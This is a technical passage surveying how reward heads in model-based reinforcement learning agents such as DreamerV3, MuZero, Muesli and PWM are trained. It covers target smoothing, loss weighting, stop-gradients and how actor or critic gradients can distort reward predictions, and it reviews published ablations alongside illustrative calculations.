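*M³* (Cohen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses classification to train the reward head and critic of its agent, called Simulus in a later version of the paper. Simulus uses 128 bins and spreads each target over neighbouring bins in a bell curve instead of dividing it between two. Its decoder averages before applying symexp, so the caution about the 300 reward applies to it.

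The paper reports an experiment that disabled one component at a time on eight Atari games and eight simulated control tasks. Removing classification lowered the score. But classification was used to predict both the rewards and the critic's returns, so the drop may have come entirely from a worse critic. The paper does not report the reward head's accuracy.

Simulus also shows that an accurate reward head may describe only part of what an agent pursues. Its actor learns from the predicted reward plus a bonus for reaching situations where several copies of the prediction network disagree. On the control tasks, the bonus has a weight of 10 and the predicted reward has a weight of 1. Because the bonus is added outside the head, the head's output can still match environment reward, but an auditor who reads only the head will miss the agent's incentive to explore.

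### Smoothing the target

DreamSmooth, Lee and colleagues' remedy, spreads each reward over nearby steps before training, so that timing matters less. This takes one extra line of code, which smooths the rewards in each episode as the agent stores it. The head then learns only from the smoothed rewards.

The Gaussian (bell-shaped) smoothing they used turns an isolated reward of 1 into a low hump with a peak of about 0.13. A reader can still estimate the reward's size by summing the whole hump, unless another reward is close enough to overlap with it. A builder who wants to remove the reward by editing the head would also have to lower the whole hump. The replay data contain only smoothed rewards, so anyone who wants to test fidelity later needs to store the originals separately.

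Gaussian smoothing uses rewards from before and after the current step. In the table of four targets, the smoothed value at step 2 is 0.33 only because the robot goes on to shelve the parcel. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the same state would have a different target under a different policy.

They also tested an exponential moving average, which spreads rewards only to later steps. Their update keeps 70% of a reward at its own step and passes the rest forward, turning the example into 0, 0, 0.70, 0.21, 0.06. They prove that this kind of smoothing doesn't change which policy is best, provided the agent's state includes its history. If a reward comes on an episode's final step, there are no later steps to receive the remaining 30%, so the head would learn to predict 0.7 for a success worth 1.

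In Crafter, Lee and colleagues measured how often the head detected each of 19 achievements at the exact step. The Gaussian-smoothed head did better on 15 of them. This measures reward prediction directly, but it favours smoothing in two ways. A detection required an output above half of the head's own target, so the ordinary head needed more than 0.5, while about 0.07 could be enough for the smoothed one. The measure also doesn't count false alarms.

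False alarms appear to have affected performance. Gaussian smoothing improved scores in the three robot environments but lowered them in Crafter, where the ordinary head missed most of the rewards. Lee and colleagues suspected that predicting rewards in advance caused the drop, so they compared versions that spread each reward only to later steps, only to earlier steps, or both ways. Spreading only to later steps gave the best Crafter score of the three and fewer false alarms, while spreading only to earlier steps, which makes the head predict rewards in advance, gave the worst score.

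For the robot environments, they attribute the higher scores to better reward prediction, on the grounds that nothing else changed. But smoothing also changes the rewards that the actor and critic learn from. Rewards spread over many steps may be easier to learn from even if the head is no more accurate, so the higher scores could come from either effect or both.

### When the image loss swamps the reward loss

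The choice of target makes little difference if the latent state lacks the information needed to predict it. In Dreamer, the latent state must also hold enough information to reconstruct the camera image. A 64-by-64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, while the reward is a single number. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2023) found in *HarmonyDream* that DreamerV2's reward loss was about a hundred times smaller than its image loss. DreamerV3's two-hot reward loss is larger, but they still found a hundredfold gap on one set of robot tasks.

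The image loss affects the reward head only through the latent state, which can encode the background in detail but omit whether the gripper is holding anything.

Ma and colleagues first raised the reward-loss weight from 1 to 10 and 100 on three simulated robot tasks, and the agents learned much faster. Removing the image loss gave worse and less consistent results, so the reward alone did not provide enough information to learn a good latent state.

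To remove differences in the data each agent collected, they then trained agents with different weights on one fixed set of stored experience from a task in which a robot pulls up a lever. In the one sequence they show, the robot fails to lift the lever. With a weight of 1, the world model had learned a false association between the movements of the robot and the lever, and it predicted the wrong rewards. A weight of 100 corrected these errors. On all three tasks, a separate network could also recover the positions of important objects more accurately from latent states trained with a higher weight. The example sequence is the only direct evidence about reward accuracy, since recovering object positions tests the latent state and the other results are scores.

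A suitable weight varies between tasks, so HarmonyDream adjusts it during training. It divides each loss L by a learned number σ and adds a penalty that stops σ from growing without limit:

L / σ + log(1 + σ)

The weight on a loss is 1/σ, which rises as the loss gets smaller. For an average reward loss of 0.01, the best σ gives a weight of about 9.5. With log σ as the penalty, the weight would be 100. Ma and colleagues used log(1 + σ) instead because such large weights can make training unstable. With this method, DreamerV2 achieved over 90% success on an assembly task that the original agent failed to learn. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) applies the same kind of balancing to an agent with three additional world-model losses, which make the weights harder to set by hand.

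Balancing the losses can give the head better information, but it doesn't change which predictions give the lowest reward loss. HarmonyDream would set a weight of about 31 for the head that always outputs zero in the 1,000-step example. Multiplying every error in that table by 31 leaves the same head with the lowest loss. This may be why Ma and colleagues saw only marginal gains in Crafter, where the images are simple but DreamerV3's head missed most of the rewards.

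## Keeping actor and critic gradients out of the head

The actor and critic losses can conflict with the reward loss. The actor's loss falls when predicted reward rises, and the critic's loss falls when its estimates agree with the predicted rewards, so changing the reward head could lower either loss even if the environment's reward stays the same. Blocking every gradient between the actor and the head would be stricter than necessary, because some actors learn from gradients that pass through the head.

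### Passing through the head without changing it

An actor that outputs continuous actions, such as motor forces, can learn from the slope of the predicted reward, which is how much the prediction changes when the action changes slightly. The backward pass computes this slope by going back through the head to the action, then continues to the actor's parameters. The calculation uses the head's parameters but doesn't require updating them. In the pseudocode below, `gradient(loss, parameters)` returns the slope of the loss with respect to the listed parameters only.

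```
# The gradient passes through the head, and only the actor changes
action = actor(latent_state)
loss = -reward_head(latent_state, action)
actor.parameters -= step * gradient(loss, actor.parameters)
```

In the next version, the same loss also updates the head.

```
# The actor's loss changes the actor and the head
action = actor(latent_state)
loss = -reward_head(latent_state, action)
g_actor, g_head = gradient(loss, [actor.parameters, reward_head.parameters])
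actor.parameters -= step * g_actor
reward_head.parameters -= step * g_head
```

Suppose the actor's only parameter is the action itself, currently 2, and the environment's reward is 0.4 times the action. The head has learned this exactly, so it multiplies the action by 0.4 and predicts 0.8. With a step size of 0.1, the first version moves the action to 2.04, where the head and the environment both give 0.816. The second version also moves the action to 2.04 but raises the head's parameter from 0.4 to 0.6, so the head predicts 1.224 while the environment still gives 0.816.

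The two versions are easy to confuse in code. In PyTorch, an ordinary backward pass adds to the stored gradient of every trainable parameter it reaches, including the head's. If the code trains the actor and then updates the world model without clearing the stored gradients, the world model's optimizer applies the actor's gradient to the head. Freezing the head's parameters during the actor's step prevents this and still lets the gradient pass through the head to the actor.

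*PWM* (Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues, 2024) uses the first version. Its agent learns a world model from stored experience of many tasks, then trains a separate actor for each task. The actor's objective is the sum of the head's predicted rewards over an imagined rollout, plus the critic's estimate at the end. The gradient passes back through the critic, the head and the predicted transitions, but updates only the actor. *Combining Reconstruction and Contrastive Methods for Multimodal Representations in RL* (Becker, Mossburger and colleagues, 2023) follows the same rule in an agent that combines camera images with a robot's internal sensors. The actor's gradient passes through the learned dynamics, while the world model learns only from its own losses, which include reward prediction.

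Even a protected, accurate head may train such an actor poorly. The delivery robot earns 0 until the parcel is on the shelf and 1 when it is. A perfectly accurate head is flat on both sides of that moment, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the actor no direction for improvement.

Georgiev and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thrown ball that sticks to a wall if it hits it. The goal is to find the angle that sends the ball furthest, but the wall makes the distance jump as the angle changes. They trained two networks to predict the distance, then used each one to search for the best angle by following the slope of its predictions. The smoother network had a larger prediction error than the other (1.13 versus 0.71), but the angle it led to sent the ball only 3.47 short of the best distance, compared with 16.05 for the more accurate network.

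The same pattern appeared with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. World models with less smoothing had a lower error but eventually produced worse policies. That error combines reward and latent-state predictions, so the result doesn't show that the reward head became less accurate. But a builder who tunes such an agent by score may choose a less accurate world model.

### How the actor's objective inflates the head

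The following calculation illustrates how wrong the reward head can become if the actor's loss updates it. It is not a published result.

Assume that the head has an independent output for each state, so that changing one prediction leaves the others alone. A state has density p in the imagined rollouts that train the actor and density q in the replay data that train the head. The actor's objective, to raise r̂, contributes −p r̂ to the total loss, and the reward loss contributes ηq(r̂ − r)²:

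L = −p r̂ + ηq(r̂ − r)²

The loss is lowest where its derivative, −p + 2ηq(r̂ − r), equals zero, which gives

r̂ = r + p / (2ηq)

The inflation, p / (2ηq), depends on the reward-loss weight and on how much more often the state appears in imagination than in the data:

| Weight η | Inflation where p = q | Inflation where p = 10q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

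Where the replay data contain no example of a state, q is zero and the prediction rises without limit.

If p equals q everywhere and η is 1, the head adds 0.5 to every state. This keeps the order of the rewards but can still change behaviour. An agent that can end an episode early would have a new reason to keep going, since each step seems to earn an extra 0.5.

Uneven densities are more harmful. Suppose the delivery robot's imagined rollouts visit an empty corner ten times as often as the replay data do. The head values the corner at 5 and a shelved parcel, where the densities are equal, at 1.5. The actor learns to favour the corner, which raises p there and inflates the prediction further. If the robot then acts in the real warehouse, its visits to the corner enter the replay data and raise q too. This reduces the inflation, but the prediction is still 0.5 too high even when the densities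 match. With a fixed dataset, q never rises, so the inflation isn't reduced.

A real head shares parameters between states, so the inflation would spread to similar states and the formula would no longer be exact. In the extreme case, where the head can only shift all its outputs by the same amount, that shift is 1/(2η) regardless of the densities.

Training the head by classification doesn't solve the problem, and can make it much worse. Suppose a state never earns a reward, p = q and η = 1, and the head divides its probability between a bin at 0 and a bin at 20. Moving probability to the upper bin raises the predicted reward proportionally, while the classification loss grows slowly until very little probability remains at 0. The total loss is lowest with 95% of the probability on the upper bin, which gives a predicted reward of 19. The bins Hafner and colleagues describe for DreamerV3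 extend to about 485 million, so a leak from the actor's loss could be very large.

The barrier also has to cover the world model. If the actor's loss can change the predicted transitions, gradient descent can lower that loss by making the model predict that every action leads to a shelved parcel. The head would still correctly predict a reward of 1 for a shelved parcel, but the latent state it receives would represent an outcome that won't happen.

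### Which loss updates which part

The main published agents of this type update the reward head's parameters using only the reward loss. They differ in which losses shape the latent state and in how the actor learns.

The table below includes three agents not yet discussed. *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) describes Muesli as a member of the MuZero family that looks only one step ahead to build its policy targets. TD-MPC2 plans with a learned world model when it acts, and PWM reuses that model. MuDreamer (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) is built from DreamerV3 but doesn't learn its latent state by reconstructing images.

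| Agent | Updates the head | Updates the latent state | How the actor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 1 | Reward loss | Image, reward and latent-prediction losses | Gradient through the head and dynamics |
| DreamerV2 | Reward loss | As Dreamer 1 | Gradient through the head and dynamics, Reinforce, or a mix |
| DreamerV3 | Reward loss | As Dreamer 1, and possibly the critic's loss on replay data | Reinforce |
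| MuZero | Reward loss | Reward, value and policy losses | Imitates the result of a search |
| Muesli | Reward loss | Reward, value and policy losses | Imitates a one-step look-ahead, plus a policy gradient |
| TD-MPC2 | Reward loss | Reward and latent-prediction losses, and possibly the critic's | Gradient through the critic |
| PWM | Reward loss | Reward and latent-prediction losses | Gradient through the head, dynamics and critic |
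| MuDreamer | Reward loss | Reward, value, action-prediction and latent-prediction losses | Gradient through the head and dynamics for continuous actions, Reinforce for discrete ones |

Reinforce trains an actor without using gradients from the head. The agent samples actions in imagination and compares the return that follows with the critic's estimate. Training then makes an action more likely if the return was higher than the estimate and less likely if it was lower. DreamerV3 puts a stop-gradient around the difference between the return and the estimate, so the head's predictions enter the actor's loss as constants. This is the strictest barrier in the table, because the actor's gradient neither changes the head nor passes through it.

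MuZero avoids the inflation in another way. Its actor learns to match the action frequencies from the tree search, so a rise in predicted reward does not by itself lower the actor's loss. But the gradient of that loss does enter the shared network, so it can change the reward head's input.

Published descriptions of DreamerV3 are inconsistent about how its actor is trained. Hafner and colleagues specify Reinforce for both discrete and continuous actions. Burchi and Timofte, who follow DreamerV3's method for learning behaviour, pass gradients through the model for continuous actions. Georgiev and colleagues say in one passage that DreamerV3's actor learns without such gradients, but in another they list DreamerV3 among the methods that use them.

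The equations also don't show which parameters the critic's loss trains. DreamerV3 trains its critic on imagined rollouts with a weight of 1 and on replay data with a weight of 0.3. The replay part helps when rewards are hard to predict, because it uses rewards from the environment. Hafner and colleagues write the critic's loss as a function of the critic's parameters alone, but they don't specify in their method section whether the replay part also trains the encoder. The same question arises for TD-MPC2, because the table's entry for its latent state comes from the loss that Georgiev and colleagues use in PWM.

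An auditor should check whether the code applies a stop-gradient to the latent state both where the reward head reads it and where the critic's replay loss reads it. If these stop-gradients are configurable, the auditor should check the settings used in the run that trained the agent. A more direct test is to compute the gradient of the critic's replay loss with respect to the encoder's parameters. If any component is nonzero, the critic can change the reward head's input.

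### How the critic can change the head's input

A critic that shares an encoder with the reward head can shift the latent state and also remove a distinction that the head needs. Suppose the delivery robot is about to shelve a parcel, with a reward of 1 now and later rewards worth 1. In another situation it is in a corridor, with no reward now and later rewards worth 2.11. With a discount factor of 0.9, both situations have a total value of 1.9. The critic's loss would be just as low if the encoder gave both the same latent state. The head would then have to make the same prediction for both, and if they were equally common, its best prediction would be 0.5.

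The reward loss works against this merger only if its gradient reaches the encoder, which is a separate design choice. Otherwise, no adjustment of the head can recover the missing distinction.

Values also change whenever the policy improves, while the reward for shelving a parcel stays at 1. If the critic's loss shapes the latent state, that state will therefore keep changing during training, and the reward head must keep adjusting to it. The reward loss makes that adjustment for situations in the replay data. When a situation has dropped out of the data, the head may keep predicting from a changed latent state without any correction.

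How much this matters depends on how the losses are weighted. Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero agents with a policy loss weight of 1 and a value loss weight between 0.25 and 0.5. MuZero has no loss that ties its latent state to observations, so the reward, value and policy losses determine everything that state contains.

Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero with an added loss for reconstructing observations in five environments. Final scores changed little, but agents began improving sooner in four of the five. They concluded that the model had become more accurate, but they don't report the reward head's error separately. A reconstruction loss encourages the encoder to distinguish situations that happen to have the same value, so it is a sensible addition if the critic's loss is allowed to shape the latent state.

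Muesli uses a policy gradient alongside its imitation loss. Farquhar and colleagues note that the policy gradient doesn't update the model, but in their notation the model is only the part that predicts the next latent state and reward. The encoder is separate, so an auditor should not assume that the policy gradient leaves it unchanged too.

### Making rewards and values agree

Some training methods deliberately let information flow between the reward head and the critic. Farquhar and colleagues call a model and critic self-consistent if the critic's estimate for each imagined state equals the predicted reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The true rewards, transitions and values have this property, so training for it might make better use of limited data. But a model and critic that predict zero reward and zero value everywhere are also self-consistent, so the agent still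 needs losses that compare its predictions with the environment.

Three ways to reduce the mismatch in imagined rollouts were tested. The direct form treats the reward and the next value as a fixed target and adjusts the current value. The reverse form holds the current value fixed and adjusts the reward and the next value. The residual form adjusts all three.

The delivery robot's left turn shows the difference. Suppose the critic's estimate for the junction itself is 3.6, while the predicted reward of 0 and the later value of 3 are together worth 2.7. The table shows what happens when gradient descent on the three outputs removes this mismatch, with the transitions fixed and no other loss. These numbers are also illustrative, not published results.

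| Form | Predicted reward | Value after the turn | Value at the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Reverse | 0.50 | 3.45 | 3.6 |
| Residual | 0.32 | 3.29 | 3.28 |

Only the direct form does not update the reward. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that this is an advantage, because agents usually learn the reward well from real experience alone. They add that the reward may stay the same as the policy changes, whereas in agents like MuZero the learned transitions depend on the policy.

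The first experiments compared the three forms on small, randomly generated decision problems, with a separate number stored for each state and action. When the task was to estimate the value of a random policy, the direct form sped up learning, the residual form did not help and the reverse form hurt. When the agent also had to choose actions, the differences were smaller, but the direct form still did best.

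They then added each form to a version of Muesli and trained it on five Atari games and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The residual form did badly, perhaps because the agent drifted toward trivial solutions such as zero everywhere. The reverse form helped in several environments, and the direct form helped in all but one. These results are value errors and scores, so they don't show how far the reverse and residual forms distorted the reward head. The reverse form's gains are also a warning that an agent can score better with a loss that trains its reward head on the critic's estimates.

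In the small problems, the direct form protects the reward completely, since each stored reward belongs to a fixed state. In Muesli, it protects only the reward head's parameters, because the direct loss still changes the network that predicts the latent states the head takes as input.

Keeping actor and critic gradients out of the head does not protect the other parts from errors in the head. Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the initial rewards in the small problems. As the noise grew, both the direct form and a method that updates only the critic got worse, but the direct form did so faster. Errors in the reward could spread to the transitions and from there further damage the values. The head therefore needs to be accurate before other parts learn from it.

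### The case for letting the critic's loss in

The experiments provide some support for letting the critic's loss change the latent state, but none for letting the actor's loss do so.

*Reinforcement Learning with World Model* (Liu, Gu and Liu, 2020) compares the options most directly. In its agent, a network with memory computes a latent state that a model head, a critic and an actor all take as input. The paper tests six combinations of the model, value and policy losses for training the shared network on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The model and value losses together gave the best score, ahead of either alone. In all three combinations that included the policy loss, the policy became nearly random.

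Liu and colleagues suggest that the policy loss may be too strong for this purpose. The reason may be more specific. The loss falls as the critic's score for the chosen action rises. If the loss can also change the latent state, gradient descent can raise the score by moving that state to wherever the critic's output is high, without finding a better action. This would be the inflation problem with the critic in place of the reward head. Liu and colleagues block the policy loss in their final agent for a related reason, to avoid feedback loops between the actor and the critic.

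The experiment covers one task and measures only the score. The model loss, as written, compares predicted and actual latent states and contains no reward term, so the result is not direct evidence about a reward head.

MuDreamer provides broader evidence for the value loss. It has two value networks. The value predictor learns from returns that combine replayed rewards with its own later estimates, and its loss shapes the latent state. The critic learns from imagined rewards and guides the actor. Without the value predictor, the mean score over 20 simulated control tasks fell from 784.7 to 628.8, and the agent matched or beat the full version on only 5 of them. Removing both the value predictor and the part that predicts past actions lowered the mean to 505.4.

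Burchi and Timofte also trained a decoder to reconstruct images from the latent state, with a stop-gradient so that the decoder's loss couldn't change that state. On most tasks, the reconstructions got worse when they removed the value predictor or the action predictor. The value loss therefore seems to have helped the latent state keep information about the scene, as well as helping the actor. But no image loss shapes MuDreamer's latent state, so an agent that uses one might gain less from the value loss.

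The value predictor's targets contain rewards that the environment returned, so errors in the reward head don't enter them. A critic trained on imagined rewards would carry those errors back into the latent state. If the builder of another agent wants value information in the latent state, training on replayed rewards is safer than training on imagined ones.

Farquhar and colleagues found that a strict barrier can also lower performance. Using imagined rollouts to update only Muesli's critic consistently lowered scores, while updating the model as well usually raised them. They contrast this with Dreamer, which succeeds at training only the actor and critic in imagination. This may be because Dreamer's world model learns to predict observations, while Muesli's learns only what helps predict rewards, values and policies, though the two agents differ in many other ways.

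The choice is easier for the actor. A builder can train it with gradients passed through a frozen head and world model, or use Reinforce, which doesn't need those gradients. Neither method requires the actor's loss to change what the head predicts.

### Whether anyone has measured the drift

None of these experiments tracked the reward head's error against environment reward while changing which losses could reach the head. Liu and colleagues measured scores, Farquhar and colleagues measured value errors and scores, and Burchi and Timofte measured scores and inspected reconstructed images. Georgiev and colleagues reported world-model error, but varied the model's smoothness, not which losses could reach the head. He and colleagues compared MuZero's predicted rewards with real ones, but didn't vary this either.

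The case against letting the actor's loss update the head therefore rests on the mathematics, and the near-random policies in Liu and colleagues' experiment support it indirectly. The effect of the critic's loss on the head is less certain. It could make the head worse by merging situations that earn different rewards, or better by adding information about the scene, as it seems to have done in MuDreamer.

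A fairly small experiment could separate these effects. A builder could train two agents on the same fixed replay data, one with a stop-gradient between the latent state and the critic and one without, and record the reward head's error on held-out data throughout training. Using fixed data prevents differences in experience from affecting the comparison, as in Ma and colleagues' test of reward-loss weights. If the error stays as low without the stop-gradient as with it, the builder can let the critic's gradients shape the latent state with no measured loss of fidelity on similar data.

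## Deciding whether the reward loss may shape the world model

With stop-gradients around the actor and critic, only the reward loss trains the reward head. By default, this loss also trains the world model, but a builder can prevent this by applying a stop-gradient to the latent state before passing it to the reward head.

```
# The reward loss trains the head and the world model
prediction = reward_head(latent_state)

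# The reward loss trains only the head
prediction = reward_head(stop_gradient(latent_state))
```

The reward head learns from the same rewards whether or not its loss shapes the world model. With a stop-gradient, the head can use only the information that the other losses put into the latent state, which may not include a small detail that decides the reward. The latent state is also less specific to one reward, so a builder who later changes the reward can train a new head on it without changing the rest of the world model.

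### When the gradient makes a difference

A small calculation shows when this choice matters. It is not a published result.

Suppose each shelf in the delivery robot's warehouse has a lamp. Putting a parcel on a shelf earns a reward of 1 if the lamp is green and 0 if it is red, and the two colours are equally common. The latent state has room for one more detail. Recording the floor-tile pattern would lower the average image loss by 5, while recording the lamp, which covers only a few pixels, would lower it by 0.2.

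If the latent state omits the lamp, the head's best prediction for placing a parcel is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every time. If the robot places a parcel on a fraction f of steps, recording the lamp lowers the average reward loss by 0.25f.

With the reward gradient stopped, training favours the tiles, and no value of η changes that. With the gradient flowing, training favours the lamp only if

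0.2 + 0.25fη > 5, or η > 19.2 / f

| How often the robot places a parcel | Weight η needed to record the lamp |
|---|---|
| Every step | 19.2 |
| 1 step in 10 | 192 |
| 1 step in 100 | 1,920 |

A real network can record a detail partially, so it wouldn't switch at an exact threshold. But the calculation gives two reasons why stopping the reward gradient might change nothing. The lamp might be large enough that the network records it from the image loss alone, or the reward gradient might be too weak to get the lamp recorded even when it isn't stopped. The reward head is accurate in the first case and predicts 0.5 in the second. Researchers can't reliably distinguish these cases from the agent's score alone.

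### Agents that reconstruct images

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) ran the largest test of this choice in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*. They trained DreamerV2 on 55 Atari games for 200 million frames each. In one version they stopped the reward gradients from reaching the latent state, and in another they stopped the image gradients. They counted a difference of up to 5% as a tie.

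Stopping the reward gradients raised the score on 15 games, lowered it on 22 and made no difference on 18. Stopping the image gradients raised it on 3, lowered it on 51 and made no difference on 1. The table gives the overall scores. A score of 1 matches a professional player in the first two columns and the human world record in the third.

| Version | Median, relative to the player | Mean, relative to the player | Mean, relative to the record, capped at 1 |
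|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 1.64 | 11.33 | 0.25 |
| No reward gradients | 1.68 | 6.18 | 0.24 |
| No image gradients | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.01 |

The fall in the middle column from 11.33 to 6.18 is weak evidence of harm because it probably comes from very few games. Hafner and colleagues warn that games where the professional played badly dominate this mean. Removing layer normalisation, an unrelated part of the network, also cut it, to 5.95, and left the other two columns almost unchanged. The count of games is weak evidence too. If each of the 37 untied games were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 22 would occur about one time in three.

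"Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models" concludes that DreamerV2 learns a general latent state from images alone. It also suggests that a latent state not specifically trained to predict past rewards may generalise better to new situations, which would explain the higher scores on 15 games. This explanation is a guess, because each agent played the game it had trained on, with the same rewards, and never had to learn a new one.

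The experiment also removed a signal that may already have been weak, because DreamerV2's reward loss can be far smaller than its image loss. A reward gradient that has little effect at its default weight might have a substantial effect at a higher one, as it did in Ma and colleagues' robot tasks.

Video Pinball, the one game where DreamerV2 clearly did worse than the agents without a world model, may be an example. The ball occupies a single pixel, and Hafner and colleagues suspect that the image loss does little to make the latent state record it. Reward gradients also reached the latent state in that agent, so if the suspicion is right, they were too weak to get the ball recorded, as with the lamp when η is too low.

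Hafner and colleagues ran a similar comparison for DreamerV3 on 14 varied tasks. Again the agent depended mainly on the image loss. But they stopped the reward and value gradients together, so the result doesn't show the effect of either one alone. A useful reward gradient and a harmful value gradient could cancel out. They report learning curves of the agent's score but no measurement of the reward head.

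The set-up of that experiment suggests that the critic's loss can change DreamerV3's latent state, which is unclear from the loss equations alone. Stopping the value gradients would have been pointless unless they normally reached the latent state.

### An agent without an image loss

An image reconstruction loss forces the latent state to keep a lot of information, whether or not it bears on the reward. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) removes this loss from DreamerV3. Its encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and the world model learns to predict the list for the next image. A stop-gradient on the target prevents this training from pulling the encoder's output toward the prediction.

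The agent trained for a million steps in Crafter, where DreamerV3's reward head had missed most of the rewards. The table gives the mean Crafter score and its standard deviation.

| Version | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 16.2 ± 2.1% |
| No reward gradients into the world model | 12.7 ± 1.6% |
| No losses aligning predicted and encoded latent states | 6.3 ± 1.9% |
| No prediction of the next image's encoding | 3.2 ± 1.2% |

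Stopping the reward gradients lowered the agent's score by about a fifth, a clearer effect than in DreamerV2. This is probably because the encoder produces the prediction target, so if it drops a detail, the target loses that detail too and the prediction gets no harder. The encoder can't change an image target in this way, and it can't change the reward either. The reward loss can therefore help keep details in the latent state that the other losses don't preserve.

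Crafter's rewards are rare, which by the lamp calculation should make the reward gradient weak. In that calculation, though, the weight the reward loss needs depends on the competing gradients, and here no image loss was training the model to represent the floor tiles.

The reward gradient did not replace the other losses. The version that scored 3.2% was still trained with it. MuDreamer, which trains its latent state on rewards, values and past actions, reached only 7.3% in the same comparison.

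Hauri and Zenke report no prediction errors for the reward head, so we don't know whether it got worse. The Crafter score gives extra weight to achievements that the agent seldom reaches, so it doesn't measure environment reward. That is why the full agent could match DreamerV3 on score while collecting less reward per episode (9.8 against 11.7).

### Do reward gradients damage a world model?

Training on rewards might also make the world model worse at predicting everything else. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) provides a test at a larger scale, using a 350-million-parameter model that largely follows the design of Dreamer 4. An encoder learns to compress video frames and is then frozen. A dynamics network learns to predict the next compressed frame from the current ones and the action.

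In one experiment, a dynamics network was first trained without rewards for 180,000 steps on video from 200 control tasks. Two versions were then trained for another 30,000 steps, one with a reward head whose gradients passed back into the dynamics network and the other still without rewards. The two were compared on held-out data from all 200 tasks.

| Measure | With reward gradients | Without rewards |
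|---|---|---|
| Improvement of predicted video over repeating the last frame | 3.14 dB | 3.01 dB |
| Prediction error with shuffled actions, relative to the error with the true ones | 1.62 | 1.67 |

Higher is better in both rows. The second row tests whether the model uses actions at all, because a model that ignored them would predict equally well with the wrong ones. Hansen and Wang report no significant difference between the versions, either here or on their three indicators of when the model's predictions go wrong.

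This result gives some support for letting the reward gradient into the world model, but it doesn't show whether the gradient improved the reward head. The version without rewards had no head to compare, and the paper doesn't report how accurately the other version's head predicted reward. A third version, with a reward head behind a stop-gradient, would have made the comparison possible.

The set-up also limited how much the reward gradients could help or harm. The dynamics network received them only in the last seventh of its training, and they couldn't reach the frozen encoder. If an encoder leaves out the lamp, training the dynamics network on rewards won't restore that information.

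Other results in the paper show how much information a frozen encoder can lose. The reconstruction of an unfamiliar maze could show the agent and the goal correctly but have the walls of a maze from the training data. In ten new tasks, Hansen and Wang trained only the dynamics network on data from a random policy, and its predicted video was 11.29 dB worse than repeating the last frame. When they also trained the encoder, the video was 2.66 dB better than repeating the last frame. These results measure video quality rather than reward prediction, but a reward head is unlikely to predict the reward for reaching the goal if its input encodes the wrong walls.

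The result also doesn't show what happens with a single reward. Hansen and Wang's reward gradients came from 200 tasks, so the network benefits less from specialising in any one of them. It might still specialise separately for each task, since many of the tasks look quite different.

In this model, the reward head reads from dedicated positions in the dynamics network. These positions can take in information from all the others but can't pass any back. This keeps the head's inputs from influencing the predicted frames in the forward pass, but the reward gradient still flows back and changes the network that predicts those frames. An auditor could mistake this design for a stop-gradient, which would block that gradient.

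### When a few pixels decide the reward

The clearest benefit of reward gradients appears in a robot simulator. In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a world model that generates video of a robot arm making a given series of movements, so that a policy can train without the real arm. Existing models of this kind often show the arm succeeding when the real arm would narrowly miss.

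For each new task, they fine-tuned the model on about 50 successful attempts and 50 that nearly succeeded, with every step labelled as success or failure. A small reward head predicts the label from the latent state, and its squared-error loss also trains the video generator. They tested the generator on 50 samples per task by checking whether each generated video ended in the same outcome as the real attempt.

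| Task | Trained with the reward head | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| First simulated task | 92% | 68% |
| Second simulated task | 90% | 70% |
| Real robot | 90% | 80% |

The paper's text describes the drop as about 30%, but its table shows drops of 24, 20 and 10 percentage points. The 10-point drop is five videos out of 50, which could be chance. The drop on the simulated tasks is harder to dismiss as chance.

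Liu and colleagues removed the head instead of stopping its gradient. The two changes should have nearly the same effect on the video generator, because the head affects it only through the gradient. The experiment is therefore a fair test of how reward gradients affect this world model.

It also fits the lamp calculation. When a gripper misses a cup by a centimetre, few pixels change, but the label changes from success to failure. Since about half of the attempts fail, recording the gripper's exact position in the latent state can reduce the reward loss substantially. Atari and Crafter don't offer such balanced examples. Leaving the near-successes out of the training data did even more damage than removing the reward head, and outcomes matched in only 60%, 66% and 54% of samples.

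Liu and colleagues also measured the reward head's accuracy directly, which none of the other experiments did. They counted a predicted reward above 0.9 as a success and checked this against the real outcome. Across eight tasks, the head was right in 76% to 94% of samples, averaging 87.25%. This shows how well the head judges whole attempts at familiar tasks, but not whether it predicts the right reward at each step. There is also no figure for a head trained behind a stop-gradient.

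Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, judged success from the same generated frames as the reward head. On the three tasks in the table, Qwen3-VL was right in 84%, 58% and 84% of samples, and the head was right in 88%, 90% and 94%. The head had trained on these tasks and Qwen3-VL had not, so the head's higher accuracy is not evidence that reward gradients in particular helped.

The reward head's predictions agreed closely with the generated videos, and Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the head is reliable. An auditor should be more cautious, because both outputs come from the same latent state. If the model wrongly predicts that the gripper caught the cup, the video will show a success and the head will probably predict a reward. Only a comparison with the real attempt can expose that error.

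### An extra head that did better in isolation

Training the reward head jointly with the world model doesn't always help. In *Make the Pertinent Salient*, Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024) trained agents on robot control tasks with driving videos in the background. Ordinary DreamerV3 failed on all six tasks in their first set. Its reward loss was evidently not enough to make the latent state focus on the robot when the image loss also required reconstructing the passing cars.

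To address this, they reconstructed only the relevant parts of the image. A separate segmentation model marks which pixels belong to the robot or to objects it needs. It makes mistakes, such as missing a leg, and the world model learns to leave the leg out too. So they added a second decoder, which predicts the mask of relevant pixels from the latent state. The agent ignores the image loss for any pixel that this mask decoder marks as relevant but the segmentation model doesn't.

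Kim and colleagues found that the agent performed better with a stop-gradient between the latent state and the mask decoder. The final agent, which uses it, scored 730 ± 75 on Cartpole Swingup, where a moving cart has to swing a pole upright. The mask decoder itself contributed little to that score, since a version that never ignored the image loss scored 719 ± 62. The difference was larger on Cheetah Run, where the final agent scored 619 and the other version scored 486.

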